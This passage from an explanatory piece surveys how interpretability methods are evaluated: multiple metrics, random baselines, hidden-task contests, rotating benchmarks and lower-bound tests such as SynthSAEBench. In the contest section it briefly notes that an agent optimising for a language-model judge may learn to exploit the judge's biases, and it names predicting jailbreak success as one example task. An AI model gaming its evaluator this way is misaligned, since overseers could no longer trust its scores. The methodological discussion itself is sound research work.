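A commenter doubted that anyone can fully understand a model, because it contains more detail than a person can hold in mind. The commenter saw little difference between the pragmatic approach and seeking only a partial account that makes some answers more reliable.

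Both sides want empirical feedback, and they disagree mainly about what to reward. To use a single ranking, researchers would have to settle that disagreement first. Separate scores for usefulness and for fidelity to the model's internal workings would show when a method does well on only one.

### Proposed remedies

Using several tests is the simplest remedy. Gevaert and colleagues recommend running a small pilot on the data of interest and keeping metrics that rank methods consistently across images but do not duplicate one another. They then recommend discarding methods that fail the randomisation test and comparing the rest with a baseline. When they tried this on ImageNet, DeepSHAP scored better on some metrics and GradCAM on others, so the procedure narrowed the choice but did not identify a single best method.

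Zhou and colleagues ask genomics researchers to apply at least three different kinds of method, compare them with random scores and shuffled sequences, and report results for all test samples. They advise stopping if the methods strongly disagree. This rule is a useful warning, but methods may disagree because they measure different things. The methods can also all fail together, as they did on SP1.

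Another proposal is to hide the tasks themselves. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* describes a contest in which an AI agent develops an interpretability method without seeing the tasks that will be used to judge it:

1. The method analyses a model and stores the result, as one might train an SAE.
2. A second agent tackles unfamiliar tasks with and without that analysis. One task might be to predict how well a jailbreak will work on new prompts.
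3. The method earns a reward if it makes the second agent more accurate or reduces the computation it needs.

The post estimates that about 25 tasks would be enough to split between training, validation and testing. It rules out language models as judges because an agent that optimises for a judge's approval may learn the judge's biases. However, its proposed procedure uses rewards from the hidden tasks to improve the first agent. After many rounds, those tasks would no longer provide an independent test, so the organisers would need to set some tasks aside for a single final evaluation.

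Hidden tasks would not settle the dispute about understanding either. The post gives a 25% chance that the contest would produce task-specific tools but no systematic insight, and a 15% chance that methods that do not interpret the model would win.

Organisers can also replace tasks regularly. Dehghani and colleagues describe how researchers have extended popular benchmarks after models mastered them, and cite proposals to keep updating benchmarks as models improve. Replacing tasks limits how long anyone can optimise for the same ones, but it makes scores from different years harder to compare.

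Finally, a benchmark's creators can specify which conclusions its scores support. The paper introducing *SynthSAEBench* calls it a "controlled lower-bound test" because an SAE that fails even when every feature is a single direction is very unlikely to work on a real language model. A high score is only a reason to run further tests, since it does not show that the SAE will work on a real model. Dehghani and colleagues similarly recommend that reviewers use benchmark results as a sanity check on a new idea, without requiring it to beat the current leader immediately.
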